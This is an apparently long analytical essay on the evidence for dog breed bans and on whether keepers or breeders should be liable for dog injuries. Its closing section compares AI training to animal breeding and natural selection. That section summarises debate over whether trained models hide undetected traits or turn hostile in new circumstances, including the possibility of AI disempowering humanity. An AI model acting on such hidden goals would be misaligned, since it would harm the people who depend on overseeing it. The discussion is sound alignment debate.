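More than 70 towns and cities in Missouri restrict dog breeds and many others do not, so the state is a convenient place to compare the two. *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024) uses records from 2010 to 2015 for 142 zip codes, 48 in places with breed laws and 94 in places without. Wyker and Gupta left out the less populated zip codes because the state suppresses very small counts.

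Places with breed laws had 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 residents a year, and places without had 99. These places might have differed in other ways that affect bites, so Wyker and Gupta used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each place was to have a breed law, given its share of young boys, rented homes and dog-owning households, and compared places with similar estimates. After matching, the rate in places with breed laws was 8% higher than elsewhere, a difference well within what chance could produce.

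The published standard error implies an interval from about 3 per cent fewer visits to about 20 per cent more, which is far more informative than the Odense result. If the restricted dogs had caused 15 per cent of visits, and the laws had halved the number of these dogs without other dogs replacing them, visits should have been about 7.5 per cent lower, which is outside the interval.

There are reasons to widen it, though. Several zip codes can belong to one town, so they are not independent tests of its law. The comparison is also a snapshot, so a town that passed a ban because it had many bites, and then brought them down to the average, would look like a town whose ban did nothing. Wyker and Gupta did not match on income, although they cite research from New York City that links income to dog bites. They also counted patients by home address, so if a child is bitten at a cousin's house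 in the next town, the bite is counted under the law of the child's home town.

The study therefore makes a large effect on emergency visits unlikely, but it does not justify its unqualified claim that these policies "have not reduced the risk". It also provides little evidence about the worst injuries, because it counts a visit for two stitches the same as a visit that ends in surgery.

### Ireland, the Netherlands and the reviews

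Irish hospital records show that the rate of admissions for dog bites rose from 1998 to 2013. Worms & Germs Blog's *Miscellaneous dog bite studies* (2015) reports that the research therefore concluded that Ireland's 1998 rules on certain breeds had failed. Children under ten made up 49 per cent of the patients but only 14 per cent of the population.

The rise in admissions weakens the claim that the rules worked well. But the records begin in the same year as the rules, so we can't compare admissions before and after, and nobody knows whether they would have risen faster without the rules. The Irish rules also require the dogs to wear muzzles in public instead of banning them, which doesn't protect children from being bitten at home.

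The Netherlands banned pit bulls for 15 years and repealed the ban in late 2008. The government had commissioned a study of the ban's effectiveness, according to the National Canine Research Council's *World-Wide Failure of Breed Specific Legislation*. Wyker and Gupta list Dutch research among the studies that found no reduction in serious injuries. If the ban had been reducing bites, they should have risen after the repeal. Jo-Rosie Haffenden, a dog behaviourist quoted in Countryfile's *Two years on*, says that bites and deaths did not increase after repeals in the Netherlands, Italy and parts of Canada, but the article gives no figures.

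Researchers in Florence found no remarkable change in the trend of bites, or in the breeds responsible, after Italy brought in a breed law. The study covered only one city and, as in Ireland, there was no comparison group.

Trembath, who counted the American ordinances, also searched the literature for studies of whether breed laws work. Only five met her criteria, of which three found some effect and two found none. She graded the evidence as very low in quality and could not combine the results into a single estimate. Still, she saw signs that the laws may reduce hospital admissions and that the effect may differ by age.

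Duncan-Sutherland, Lissaman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of dog bite prevention strategies*, reviewed 43 studies of any method for preventing bites or aggression. Fifteen examined dog-control laws, such as leash rules, control of strays and penalties for owners, and indicated that these laws can reduce bites. Breed laws "had less of an effect". Duncan-Sutherland and colleagues recommend stricter rules for all dogs over rules based on breed alone.

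The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Dog bite risk and prevention* similarly says that no one has shown that breed bans reduce the rate or severity of bites in a community, but that actively enforcing dog-control ordinances does. It adds that these may include ordinances relating to breed, a point that opponents of breed laws rarely repeat. Whether a rule works may depend partly on whether it is enforced.

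The reviews are limited by the quality of the available studies. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Risk Factors of Dog Bites in Pediatric Populations*, the plan for a new review, reports that existing reviews of legislation suffer from small samples, studies too different to combine, and an inability to establish cause.

### Britain since the XL Bully ban

Police in Britain recorded 16,040 offences in 2020 in which an out-of-control dog injured someone, and 29,400 in 2025, a rise of 83 per cent. Elliott, who reports these figures for the radio station LBC in *Britain's dog attack crisis*, writes that attacks have continued to rise despite the ban.

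Comparing 2020 with 2025 cannot show what effect the XL Bully ban had. The ban on keeping one without an exemption began in February 2024, so four of the six years from 2020 to 2025 came before it. 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, when people had few visitors, so its figure may be an unusually low starting point.

For the years in between, Countryfile gives 31,398 offences in 2023 and 32,568 in 2024, from figures the BBC obtained. Combined with Elliott's count, these would mean that most of the rise came before the ban, that offences increased another 4 per cent in its first year, and that they then fell by about 10 per cent in 2025. Supporters of the ban could cite that fall as evidence that it works.

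But the counts probably aren't comparable. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* gives 30,539 offences in England and Wales for 2023, which is 859 fewer than Countryfile's figure. That gap is nearly three-quarters as large as the reported increase from 2023 to 2024. Different newspapers asked for the data at different times and may have had replies from different police forces.

The offences also cover every kind of dog. If XL Bullies caused 5 per cent of the injuries and the ban prevented half of those, the total would fall by 2.5 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary changes from year to year.

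Researchers from the University of Liverpool and the Dogs Trust found that hospital admissions for dog bites and strikes rose by almost 55 per cent in Wales over eight years but by only 14.7 per cent in England, according to Vet Times' *Call to action following increase in dog attacks*. Both countries have the same Dangerous Dogs Act, so other things must drive these trends, and a rise in either country is poor evidence that the law has failed.

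Hospital codes combine dog bites with "strikes", which are injuries such as being knocked over. *Social Inequalities in Dog Bites and Strikes in Scotland* (Hooper, Buchanan-Smith and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using notes of calls to a health helpline. Bites alone accounted for 21,535 of the 22,509 records, so combining the two may not matter much. Changes in record-keeping matter more. Scottish emergency departments filled in the field the study relied on for 18 per cent of patients in 2011/12 and 95 per cent in 2018/19. Recorded attendances for dog injuries rose sharply after 2015, largely because staff had started recording the reason for the visit.

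Hooper and colleagues also found that people in the most deprived tenth of Scottish areas were admitted to hospital with dog injuries at 3.9 times the rate of people in the least deprived tenth. No study of a breed ban has found an effect nearly that large. Researchers who compare two towns without accounting for poverty can easily attribute a difference in injuries to the towns' dog laws when it is due to wealth.

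Deaths should be the best test of this ban, since a sharp rise in deaths in 2023 prompted it. Countryfile attributes many of the dog-related deaths between 2021 and early 2024 to XL Bully types, but gives no count by year. Fatal attacks have continued since the ban. In April 2026 alone, dogs killed a three-month-old girl near Redcar, a 19-year-old woman in Essex and a woman in her seventies in Wolverhampton. Elliott's report does not give the type of dog in any of these cases, so they are not evidence for or against the ban.

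A table of deaths by dog type before and after the ban would be less reliable than it looked. Until Defra published its definition in October 2023, police and newspapers used "XL Bully" according to their own understanding of the term. The type's share of deaths could have fallen since then because people apply the label more strictly.

Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether the ban works. Suppose, with invented figures, that dogs kill ten people in an average year and the ban prevents half of those deaths. By chance, about one year in fifteen would have five or fewer deaths without the ban, and about one year in eight would have eight or more with it. Since the government acted after a year with exceptionally many deaths, some fall was likely anyway.

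The government had estimated that there were about 10,000 XL Bullies in the UK, but owners had registered more than 55,000 by the time the ban began, according to Countryfile. Anyone who used the official estimate to work out the danger per dog therefore got a figure more than five times too high. Most of the registered dogs will live out their lives with their families, muzzled in public but not at home. If the ban works mainly by stopping breeding, its full effect will take about ten years to appear.

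Mansfield (2026), in *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*, reports that Lisa Sparkes, a criminology lecturer at Bangor University, agrees with the veterinary and welfare groups that bans don't address the causes of attacks. But a law can reduce harm without addressing those causes, just as a muzzle can stop a badly trained dog from biting.

### How many dogs would a city have to ban?

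Opponents of breed laws often rely on a calculation instead of a before-and-after study. Patronek, Slater and Marder borrowed the idea for it from medicine in *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation to illustrate limitations of breed-specific legislation* (2010). Doctors describe a treatment by the number of patients who must take it for one to benefit. The "number needed to ban" is the number of dogs a community must remove to prevent one injury a year.

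Dog Zombie (2010), a blog that summarised the paper, reports that 5,128 dogs would have to be banned to prevent one emergency visit, 30,663 to prevent one reconstructive operation and 109,495 to prevent one hospital admission. The National Canine Research Council says a city would have to ban over 100,000 dogs of whichever breed it targets to prevent one admission, and as many again to prevent a second. Few cities have 100,000 pit bulls, so the figure seems to prove that no ban could work.

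It is worth checking what the numbers count. The figure of 5,128 is exactly what comes out if 130 people in every 100,000 visit an emergency department with a dog bite each year and the banned breed causes 15 per cent of those visits:

1 ÷ (0.0013 × 0.15) = 5,128

Wyker and Gupta repeat the calculation with newer data and get 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.15) = 6,667, using a rate they describe as about 100 visits per 100,000 residents. The result is therefore a number of residents, meaning that in a population of 6,667 people, the banned breed sends one person to an emergency department each year. It cannot be a number of dogs, because the calculation doesn't include how many dogs those people own.

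The United States has roughly one dog for every four people, so 6,667 people own about 1,667 dogs. If the banned breed makes up 5 per cent of those dogs, removing all 83 of them would prevent one visit a year, assuming, as the paper does, that nobody replaces them. The published figure is therefore 80 times too high.

The same correction lowers the number of dogs per hospital admission prevented from 109,495 to about 1,370. The number grows in proportion to the visits prevented, though Wyker and Gupta write that it would grow "exponentially". The National Canine Research Council correctly says that preventing two visits takes twice as many dogs as preventing one.

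The corrected figure depends heavily on how common the breed is and on what dogs, if any, its owners get after a ban. The table still assumes 100 visits per 100,000 people and one dog for every four people. The last column also assumes that each owner replaces a banned dog with one that bites as often as the average dog of other breeds.

| Breed's share of dogs | Breed's share of visits | Dogs banned to prevent one visit a year, no replacement | Dogs banned, each replaced by an average dog |
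|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 33 | 38 |
| 5% | 15% | 83 | 119 |
| 10% | 15% | 167 | 450 |
| 5% | 5% | 250 | No number is enough |

The bottom row is the most relevant to opponents of bans. If a breed causes no more than its share of injuries, banning it prevents no injuries once people buy other dogs instead. The case against breed laws therefore depends on whether the breed is over-represented and on which dogs replace it, as it did before anyone calculated a number needed to ban.

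Because dogs rarely kill people, a breed ban has to prevent a very large number of births for each death it prevents. On the rough figures given earlier for American deaths, about one dog in two million from the most over-represented groups kills someone in a given year. If those dogs live ten years, a government would have to prevent the births of some 200,000 of them to save one life. Some people will think this worthwhile, particularly if other dogs can give their owners as much pleasure.

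### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. AVMA's *The dangerous dog debate* (2017) describes breed laws as aimed at the dogs that people believe cause the most serious attacks, and it profiles DogsBite.org, which campaigns for victims and for preventing such attacks. Supporters of this kind do not claim that pit bulls cause most bites. Yet the studies in Odense and Missouri counted every bite that reached an emergency department, and in Missouri those visits were about 30 times as common as hospital cases were in Manitoba.

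Suppose a banned type causes 5 per cent of emergency visits but 20 per cent of hospital admissions, and a ban removes half the dogs of that type with no replacements. Visits fall by 2.5 per cent and admissions by 10 per cent. A researcher who counts visits will report that the ban failed, while one who counts admissions might detect the fall. The two studies that reported falls, in Manitoba and Catalonia, both counted hospital cases. That fits the idea that a ban's effect is easier to detect among serious injuries, but hospital admissions in Ireland went up.

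Serious injuries are so uncommon that one city can hardly measure whether a ban reduces them. Winnipeg had about 20 hospital cases a year. By the usual formula, a researcher there would need more than 70 years of records before the ban, and as many after it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall. In Catalonia, which had about six million people at the time, it would have taken about 13 years on each side. Serious injuries are the ones a ban is most likely to prevent, but they take the longest to study, so a finding of "no significant effect" in a small place is very weak evidence either way.

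Enforcement varies too, and hardly anyone has measured it. Some breed laws are probably rarely enforced. The Manitoba team treated a ban as in force from the day it existed on paper, while acknowledging that enforcement varied by place and over time. Wyker and Gupta grouped outright bans with restrictions.

Prince George's County in Maryland spent more than $250,000 a year on its pit bull ban, but the county's own study in 2003 concluded that public safety had not improved. ASPCA's *Are Breed-Specific Laws Effective?* quotes the study's finding that every offence by an owner or animal was already covered by another part of the animal code, such as the leash law. That overlap would exist even if pit bulls were the most dangerous dogs in the county.

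The studies also don't account for what owners do after a ban. An owner who chose a pit bull for its looks can buy another large, muscular dog, and the owners most likely to keep a dog badly may also be the least willing to give up frightening dogs. Britain banned pit bulls in 1991 and the XL Bully, a heavier relative, 32 years later. This is only one example, and XL Bullies might have become popular anyway. To measure replacement, researchers would have to count dogs by type before and after a ban, and the Manitoba team acknowledged that they did not know whether the number of banned dogs had fallen.

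Some of the research on breed bans comes from organisations that have taken a position on them. Wyker and Gupta work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), which campaigns against breed laws. Patronek worked at a centre for shelter dogs run by an animal rescue charity in Boston. The National Canine Research Council also opposes breed laws, while DogsBite.org supports them. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Wyker and Gupta published enough detail for anyone to check theirs.

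Wyker and Gupta's bias is easier to see in how they describe other people's work. They cite the Manitoba study as finding no reduction in serious injuries, although the Manitoba team concluded that the bans may well have reduced them. A reader who relied on the Missouri paper for a summary of the research would not learn that any study had suggested bans reduce injuries. Opponents of breed laws have been citing the number needed to ban from one another for more than a decade, and none of them seems to have asked how a rate per person could produce a number of dogs.

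There is now reasonably good evidence that breed laws make little difference to ordinary bites. The Missouri data are consistent with a small benefit at most, and no sound study shows a large one. A modest reduction in injuries that put people in hospital is still possible, but nobody has measured it well. Missouri may offer a way to do so, because at least a dozen of its towns and cities, including Springfield and Independence, have repealed their breed laws since 2018, after Wyker and Gupta's data ended. Researchers could compare those places with the ones that kept their laws, before and after each repeal, and count hospital admissions as well as visits. They would also need to know how many dogs of the restricted breeds returned after the repeals.

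## Who answers for a dog that harms someone: its keeper or its breeder?

Breed laws are meant to prevent injuries. When a dog injures someone anyway, a court may have to decide who pays. Long before any government banned a breed, English and American judges had settled on a rule that depended on the kind of animal and on what its keeper knew.

The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, was strictly liable for any harm it did, so he had to pay even if he had been careful. Some legal writers now want to extend this rule to AI. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency. In *Tracey v. Solesky* (2012), the Maryland Court of Appeals quoted a textbook's reason for the rule, that a person who knowingly keeps a dangerous animal "has introduced an unusual danger into the community".

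The known tendency had to match the harm. A man who knew that his dog killed hens was not, for that reason alone, strictly liable when it bit the postman. If he knew that it bit postmen, he had to pay, whatever the cause and whether or not he knew it.

People often call this the "one free bite" rule, but a keeper could know about the danger before the first bite. In 1882 a Maryland court allowed a jury to infer that an owner knew his dogs were fierce because he tied them up by day and let them loose at night. Maryland judges were stricter about the evidence in 1969, when they held that keeping a dog in an enclosure did not prove that its owner thought it vicious, and neither did the fact that it was a German shepherd.

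### The Animals Act and the panicked horses

Parliament replaced these rules in England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under the Act, an animal's keeper is anyone who owns or possesses it, or who heads a household in which a child under 16 does. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to do severe damage. The keeper has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or the victim accepted the risk, and sometimes if the victim was trespassing.

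For a dog, a horse or any other animal that is not from a dangerous species, the victim has to establish three things:

- the animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any damage it did cause was likely to be severe;
- that likelihood came from characteristics not normally found in the species, "or not normally so found except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
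- the keeper knew of those characteristics.

The second condition has caused a lot of trouble, and in a 2012 judgment published by The National Archives, a Court of Appeal judge called its drafting "grotesque". The main case on it is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home in Devon one night in August 1996 when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse and two others had been terrified by something that was never identified, and had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and run about a mile to the main road. A county court judge decided that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had not been careless about the fencing.

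The Henleys would have to pay only if they were strictly liable. They argued that the Act required the horse to have behaved unusually for a horse in that situation, and horses normally bolt when they are frightened enough. Mirvahedy argued that it was enough that horses bolt only when badly frightened and not in ordinary conditions. The judges split three to two in his favour. Lord Nicholls, one of the majority, thought there were respectable policy arguments on both sides. He thought it could be reasonable for people to bear the cost if they choose to keep an animal that is dangerous in some circumstances, or for everyone to accept the risks of ordinary animals as part of life. He considered that choice a matter for Parliament.

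In a passage quoted in The National Archives' *Bodey v Hall*, Lord Nicholls acknowledged that it is hard to think of dangerous behaviour that Mirvahedy's reading of the Act would exclude. According to Horse & Hound's *MP calls for strict liability to be lifted*, the government later sought views on amending the Act because of the ruling's effect on insurance premiums.

Judges have since found some limits. In *Clark v Bowlt* (2006), a ridden horse drifted off a verge into a car passing at 15 miles an hour or less. The trial judge awarded the driver about £8,000, reasoning that a heavy horse was likely to do severe damage and that horses sometimes ignore their riders. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The horse's weight made severe damage likely, but horses are always heavy, and the Act covers only traits that are unusual in the species or appear at particular times. Lord Nicholls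 had made the same point about a cow that falls on someone.

A claim can also fail because the claimant cannot prove what set the animal off. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a case in which a rider sued after a horse shied on the gallops. The judge would find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and the claim failed.

For dogs, the phrase about particular circumstances closely fits the idea of a disposition. A keeper can be strictly liable for a dog that bites only when someone corners it or comes near its pups, if he knew about that tendency. He may not need to have seen it in his own animal. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* explains that the Court of Appeal found it enough for a keeper to know that horses in general behave in the way at issue at certain times.

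Comparing a dog with others of its breed can favour the keepers of the fiercest dogs. The Act counts a variety as a species, and the textbook quoted in *Tracey* reports an English ruling that the proper comparison was with dogs of the same breed. A spaniel that attacks strangers for no reason is abnormal for a spaniel, so a keeper who knows about the trait has to pay for the harm. No real breed consists entirely of dogs that attack strangers at any time, but if one did, the trait would be normal for that breed and its keepers might escape liability under this part of the Act.

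### Clifford, and a rule for pit bulls

The Maryland judges, by contrast, made breed a reason for liability. A pit bull named Clifford jumped out of his open-topped pen, which was about four feet high, and attacked a boy. His owner put him back in the same pen. Soon afterwards he jumped out again and attacked another boy, Dominic Solesky, who needed five hours of surgery, including a repair to the main artery in his leg. Dominic spent 17 days in hospital and a year in rehabilitation.

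His parents sued the landlord, Dorothy Tracey, whose lease allowed the tenant to keep two pit bulls. The trial judge ended the case against her because there was too little evidence that she knew the dog was dangerous. In April 2012 Maryland's highest court agreed that the judge had applied the existing law correctly, but changed the law by four votes to three. A victim would now have to prove only that the owner, or a landlord with the right to keep such dogs out, knew or had reason to know that the dog was a pit bull or a pit bull cross.

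The majority relied on earlier court opinions, counts of deaths and a study of patients at a trauma centre. The study covered 228 people treated for dog bites, but the breed was recorded for only 82. Three of the 29 people bitten by pit bulls died (10.3 per cent), and none of the 53 bitten by other recorded breeds did. The difference is worrying, but it rests on three deaths, and staff may have been more likely to record the breed when the dog was a pit bull or the injuries were severe. The judges also cited a report that pit bull types and Rottweilers caused 67 per cent of fatal attacks between 1979 and 1996, but the counts in their own footnote for the same years come to 108 of 279, or 39 per cent. Both percentages can be right only if the breed was unknown in about four deaths out of ten.

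Judge Greene, dissenting, objected that no expert had testified at the trial about whether pit bulls were inherently dangerous, and that an appeal court should not settle disputed statistics. He added that an owner could now avoid liability only by not having a pit bull. Judge Wilner, who had voted with the majority, replied that owners only had to take reasonable steps to keep their dogs from hurting people. Greene was right about the law, since strict liability applies to careful owners too. In practice Wilner had a point, because owners who keep their pit bulls well fenced are seldom sued.

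Wilner changed his mind about pit bull crosses, though. In August 2012 the Maryland Court of Appeals removed them from the rule because nobody had suggested that Clifford was a cross and the judges had not defined the term. Wilner wondered whether one pit bull great-grandparent would make a dog a cross.

Both chambers of Maryland's legislature wanted to overturn the ruling but took two years to agree on a replacement, according to the National Canine Research Council's *Maryland General Assembly Says No to Dog Owner Discrimination*. The governor approved the new law on 8 April 2014, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

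Under the 2014 law, if a dog of any breed injures someone, the court presumes that its owner knew or should have known it was dangerous, unless the owner proves otherwise. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2014), a judge in a jury trial cannot rule that the owner has rebutted the presumption until the jury returns its verdict. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Courts and Judicial Proceedings § 3-1901* sets out a stricter rule for dogs running at large, under which their owners are liable for any injury unless the victim was trespassing, committing a crime or provoking the dog. The liability of landlords and others who do not own the dog does not depend on its breed. A 2021 appeal ruling published by Maryland Courts held that the statute otherwise left strict liability for injuries largely unchanged.

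The presumption puts the burden on the owner, who usually knows whether the dog has snapped at people before. A visitor bitten by a neighbour's Labrador can rarely find this out. Many places go further and hold owners liable regardless of what they knew. The textbook cited in *Tracey* lists at least ten American states, including Florida, Illinois and Ohio, where a victim need not show that the particular dog was dangerous. Germany's civil code also makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable.

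### What the law asks of breeders

The judges in *Tracey* quoted earlier opinions on how people had bred pit bulls for powerful jaws, insensitivity to pain and a refusal to stop attacking. They held liable whoever had "the power of control" over the dog, and did not discuss who had bred Clifford. Wilner noted that the decision did not stop anyone from breeding pit bulls.

Other laws restrict breeding. Britain's ban on breeding from listed types applies even if the pups never hurt anyone. In England, a person who breeds three or more litters in a year, or who breeds dogs as a business, generally needs a licence from the local council. Licence conditions limit a bitch to one litter in 12 months and six in her lifetime. The breeder must also have a written programme for getting puppies used to people and everyday life, and may not breed from a dog if its genes, appearance or health make it reasonable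 to expect that doing so would harm the health or welfare of the dog or its offspring.

That last condition protects puppies, and only indirectly the people they might bite. A healthy bitch that has bitten two visitors could pass it, unless an inspector decided that a fearful temperament was bad for her pups. Germany's Animal Welfare Act also focuses on the offspring's welfare. It prohibits breeding vertebrates when breeders' knowledge gives reason to expect that the offspring will suffer because of inherited changes to their bodies, or have inherited behavioural disorders that involve suffering. The ban applies to breeders who can foresee the result from earlier litters, even if they don't know which gene is responsible.

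Norwegian courts have applied a rule of this kind to whole breeds. An animal protection society sued the national kennel club, breed clubs and several breeders over English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels. Many Cavaliers develop heart disease, and many have skulls too small for their brains. In January 2022 Oslo's district court held that breeding either breed broke the Animal Welfare Act. An appeal court limited the ruling to Cavaliers that November, and the Supreme Court upheld it in October 2023. The courts judged what breeders did, and families could keep their Cavaliers.

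The European Commission proposed common rules for dogs and cats in December 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in November 2025. The text restricts mating between close relatives and breeding from animals with extreme features that harm their health, and it requires dogs and cats to be microchipped and registered in databases that work across borders. Like the German and Norwegian rules, it mainly protects the animals, although the databases could also help trace a dangerous dog to its breeder.

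Breeders also have duties to their customers. In Britain, a puppy bought from a trader counts as goods, so it must be of satisfactory quality and fit for any purpose the buyer made known. A family that asked for a dog safe with children may have a good claim if the breeder sold them one he knew was snappish. But this claim is for breach of contract, so a neighbour's child whom the dog bites usually can't use it. The child would have to sue the breeder for negligence and prove that his carelessness caused the bite. The strongest case would be against a breeder who had seen the dog attack people and sold it without a warning.

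Manufacturers are often strictly liable for defective products, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness if the dog counted as one. American courts disagree about whether a live animal can be a product. In 1975 an Illinois court refused to apply strict liability to a Doberman that bit a child. Another Illinois court refused in a 1980 case about pigs, reasoning that living creatures have no fixed nature and keep changing with their surroundings. In 1985 an Oregon appeal court accepted that a pet skunk sold with rabies was a product.

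The skunk and Doberman cases are easier to tell apart than the split suggests. A skunk either has rabies when it is sold or doesn't, and a vet can test for it afterwards. But a dog's temper at four years old depends partly on what happened to it after the sale, and examining the dog can't show how much.

### Why the keeper pays

The simplest reason to hold the keeper responsible is that he controls the dog when the harm happens. He chooses the fence, the lead and the visitors, and he can see the dog changing. The Animals Act ties liability to possession, so a breeder who sells a puppy stops being its keeper when the buyer becomes one. Someone who abandons a dog remains its keeper until another person becomes one, so an owner can't escape liability by turning a dangerous dog loose. Making the keeper pay also gives him a reason to mend the fence, which a breeder 200 miles away cannot mend.

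It is much harder to prove that a breeder caused the harm. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the carelessness more likely than not led to the harm. In the earlier example, 2.3 per cent of dogs are irritable enough to be dangerous and heritability is 0.3. If a breeder mates an average dog with one that scores two standard deviations above average for irritability, their pups average 0.3 standard deviations above the norm. About 41 in 1,000 of these pups are dangerous, compared with 23 in 1,000 from average parents.

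For every 41 dangerous dogs the breeder produced, there would still have been about 23 if he had chosen average parents. The chance that his choice made the difference in any one case is therefore only about 44 per cent, and the victim loses. If both parents scored that high, about 76 pups in 1,000 would be dangerous, the chance would rise to 70 per cent, and the victim could win. The model is crude, but it shows how a breeder can nearly double the danger without anyone being able to prove that his choice made the difference in a single case.

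The other common reason for not holding breeders liable is that owners raise the dogs, but breeders do part of the raising. A breeder should not be liable for a buyer who beats the dog. However, a puppy usually spends its first eight weeks or so with the breeder, and the cocker spaniel study suggested that illness in that period may affect its temper. The breeder also chooses the buyer.

### Should breeders answer for more?

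A breeder chooses a dog's parents without any say from the buyer or the victim, and profits from the sale while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose one pup in 500 grows up to injure someone seriously, and the breeder must pay the victim £20,000 on average. The expected cost is £40 a pup, which the breeder could insure against and add to the price. For a line five times as dangerous, the cost would be £200, which would give breeders a financial reason to choose calmer parents.

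This is harder to apply to real breeders. An insurer would need injury records for each breeding line, and hardly anyone keeps them. Strict liability would also fall most heavily on breeders who register their litters and can be found. Those who sell puppies in car parks would avoid it and undercut them. If victims could always claim against the breeder, some keepers might become less careful, although a court could prevent that by making the keeper pay first and letting him recover a share from the breeder.

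The best argument for holding breeders responsible is that they are better placed than anyone else to notice aggression running in a family of dogs. A breeder may produce dozens of dogs from the same parents and could hear about all of them by keeping in touch with buyers, whereas a keeper knows only one. Among the springers, only someone comparing families could have noticed that aggression was more common in one sire's descendants.

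Even so, several serious biters from one breeder can be bad luck. Suppose that one dog in 100 bites someone seriously. A breeder who has sold 60 pups should expect fewer than one serious biter, but out of 1,000 equally good breeders who had each sold that many, about 20 would have three or more by chance. A court that made every breeder with that record pay for all later bites would punish some of them for bad luck. It would be fairer to require such a breeder to warn new buyers and to stop using those parents until he had investigated the cause.

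This would extend the old rule about tame animals from a dog to a line of dogs. A breeder with no reason to suspect his line would not be liable for its temperament. One who kept breeding after several reports of serious bites would have known of a dangerous tendency, even if he didn't know which genes were involved. Courts could also make it easier to prove that he helped cause the harm, as Maryland did with proof of knowledge, by presuming that the choice of parent dogs contributed to the bite unless he showed that it probably hadn't.

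Breeders might stop asking about the dogs they have sold, because those who heard nothing would not be held responsible. English law already has most of what is needed to prevent this. Breeders must have puppies microchipped and register themselves as the first keeper, so officials who seize a dog after an attack could often find out who bred it. But the microchipping rules do not require anyone to tell the breeder about the attack.

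## How far is training an AI model like breeding an animal?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described building a model as "more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming" in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), though it called the analogy imperfect. Its staff could not foresee every question users would ask, so they wrote guidelines for a few kinds of request. Human reviewers rated sample answers against the guidelines, and the model generalised from those ratings to other requests.

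Dog training resembles fine-tuning more than it resembles the rest of AI training. A dog trainer starts with a dog, while developers start with random numbers and have a fluent model before any reviewer rates an answer. A dog's pups don't inherit what he learned, but developers often build the next version of a model from the weights of the last, so the effects of one round of training carry over to the next. They also train several versions, test them and keep the best, which is selection in a fairly literal sense. In those respects they work more like breeders than dog trainers.

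### Natural selection or selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI resembles natural selection and will go wrong in a similar way. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they are arguing against the intuitive idea that developers who keep selecting friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs.

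Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes. It gave people desires that used to have that result, such as a liking for sugar and sex, but no wish to spread their genes. When their surroundings changed, people kept these desires, but the desires often no longer had that result, and people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. They think a model will acquire whatever tendencies led to high scores in training, and that those tendencies may have different results once its circumstances change. Elmore, who has a background in evolutionary biology, supports them in *AI is found, not designed*. She regards natural selection and gradient descent, the optimiser's method of repeated small corrections, as basically the same kind of local search.

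The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks powerful AI could well disempower humanity, but in his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can deliberately shape training, and preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He expected that people who bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would get both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of people today.

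Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that natural selection could not act against a craving for ice cream because early humans had none. Developers, by contrast, can see a model do something unwanted and penalise that behaviour in the next round of training.

Developers can also make much finer corrections than either breeders or natural selection. Choosing one fox out of twenty provides about as much information as four yes-or-no answers (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3), once per generation. An optimiser corrects every weight separately at every training step.

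None of this guarantees a good result, as Muir's hens showed. *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue about AI between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist cites aggressive hens and an experiment in which insects selected for small populations cannibalized larvae instead of breeding more slowly. The optimist replies that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Muir's experiment supports both views. He got peaceful birds by changing what he measured, but farmers had spent decades selecting the wrong way, and they had far fewer traits to watch than the developer of a language model does.

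A common reply to the breeding comparison is that a breeder starts with an animal whose core traits are fixed. Each pup differs only slightly from its parents, so even the pups in a bad litter keep those traits. Developers start with random weights, and many different networks could pass the same tests. Tigers can be bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Similarly, a trained model could have a striking trait that none of its tests could detect.

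This argument is weaker if it assumes that every network that passes the tests is equally likely. Training tends to find relatively simple solutions, and a developer who can see the training data has some idea of what a simple solution will look like. But nobody has shown that the simplest solution is also the safe one. The argument also applies less to fine-tuning, which starts with a model that already has fairly stable habits from earlier training. That model is more like the breeder's dog, and recent experiments suggest that much of how it will change can be predicted from its starting state.

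The reply about changed conditions is harder to answer. People went from small groups of hunter-gatherers to industrial societies with many more ways of satisfying their desires. An AI model might go from answering questions to running businesses or laboratories, with options it never had in training. Developers can't fully rehearse that change, because giving a model real power in a test is dangerous and giving it pretend power may not be convincing. Breeders mostly avoid this problem because they breed dogs for homes and test them in homes. Breeding also fails when animals are bred in one setting and kept in another, as with hens selected in single cages and then housed together.

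Some optimists reject both comparisons. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, describes Zador and LeCun's argument that AIs will not develop human-like drives for dominance because AIs are not products of natural selection. However, a model can pick up hostile behaviour from text people wrote, without any struggle for survival, and a series of experiments has shown how easily models display it.

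### Insecure code and unrelated harm

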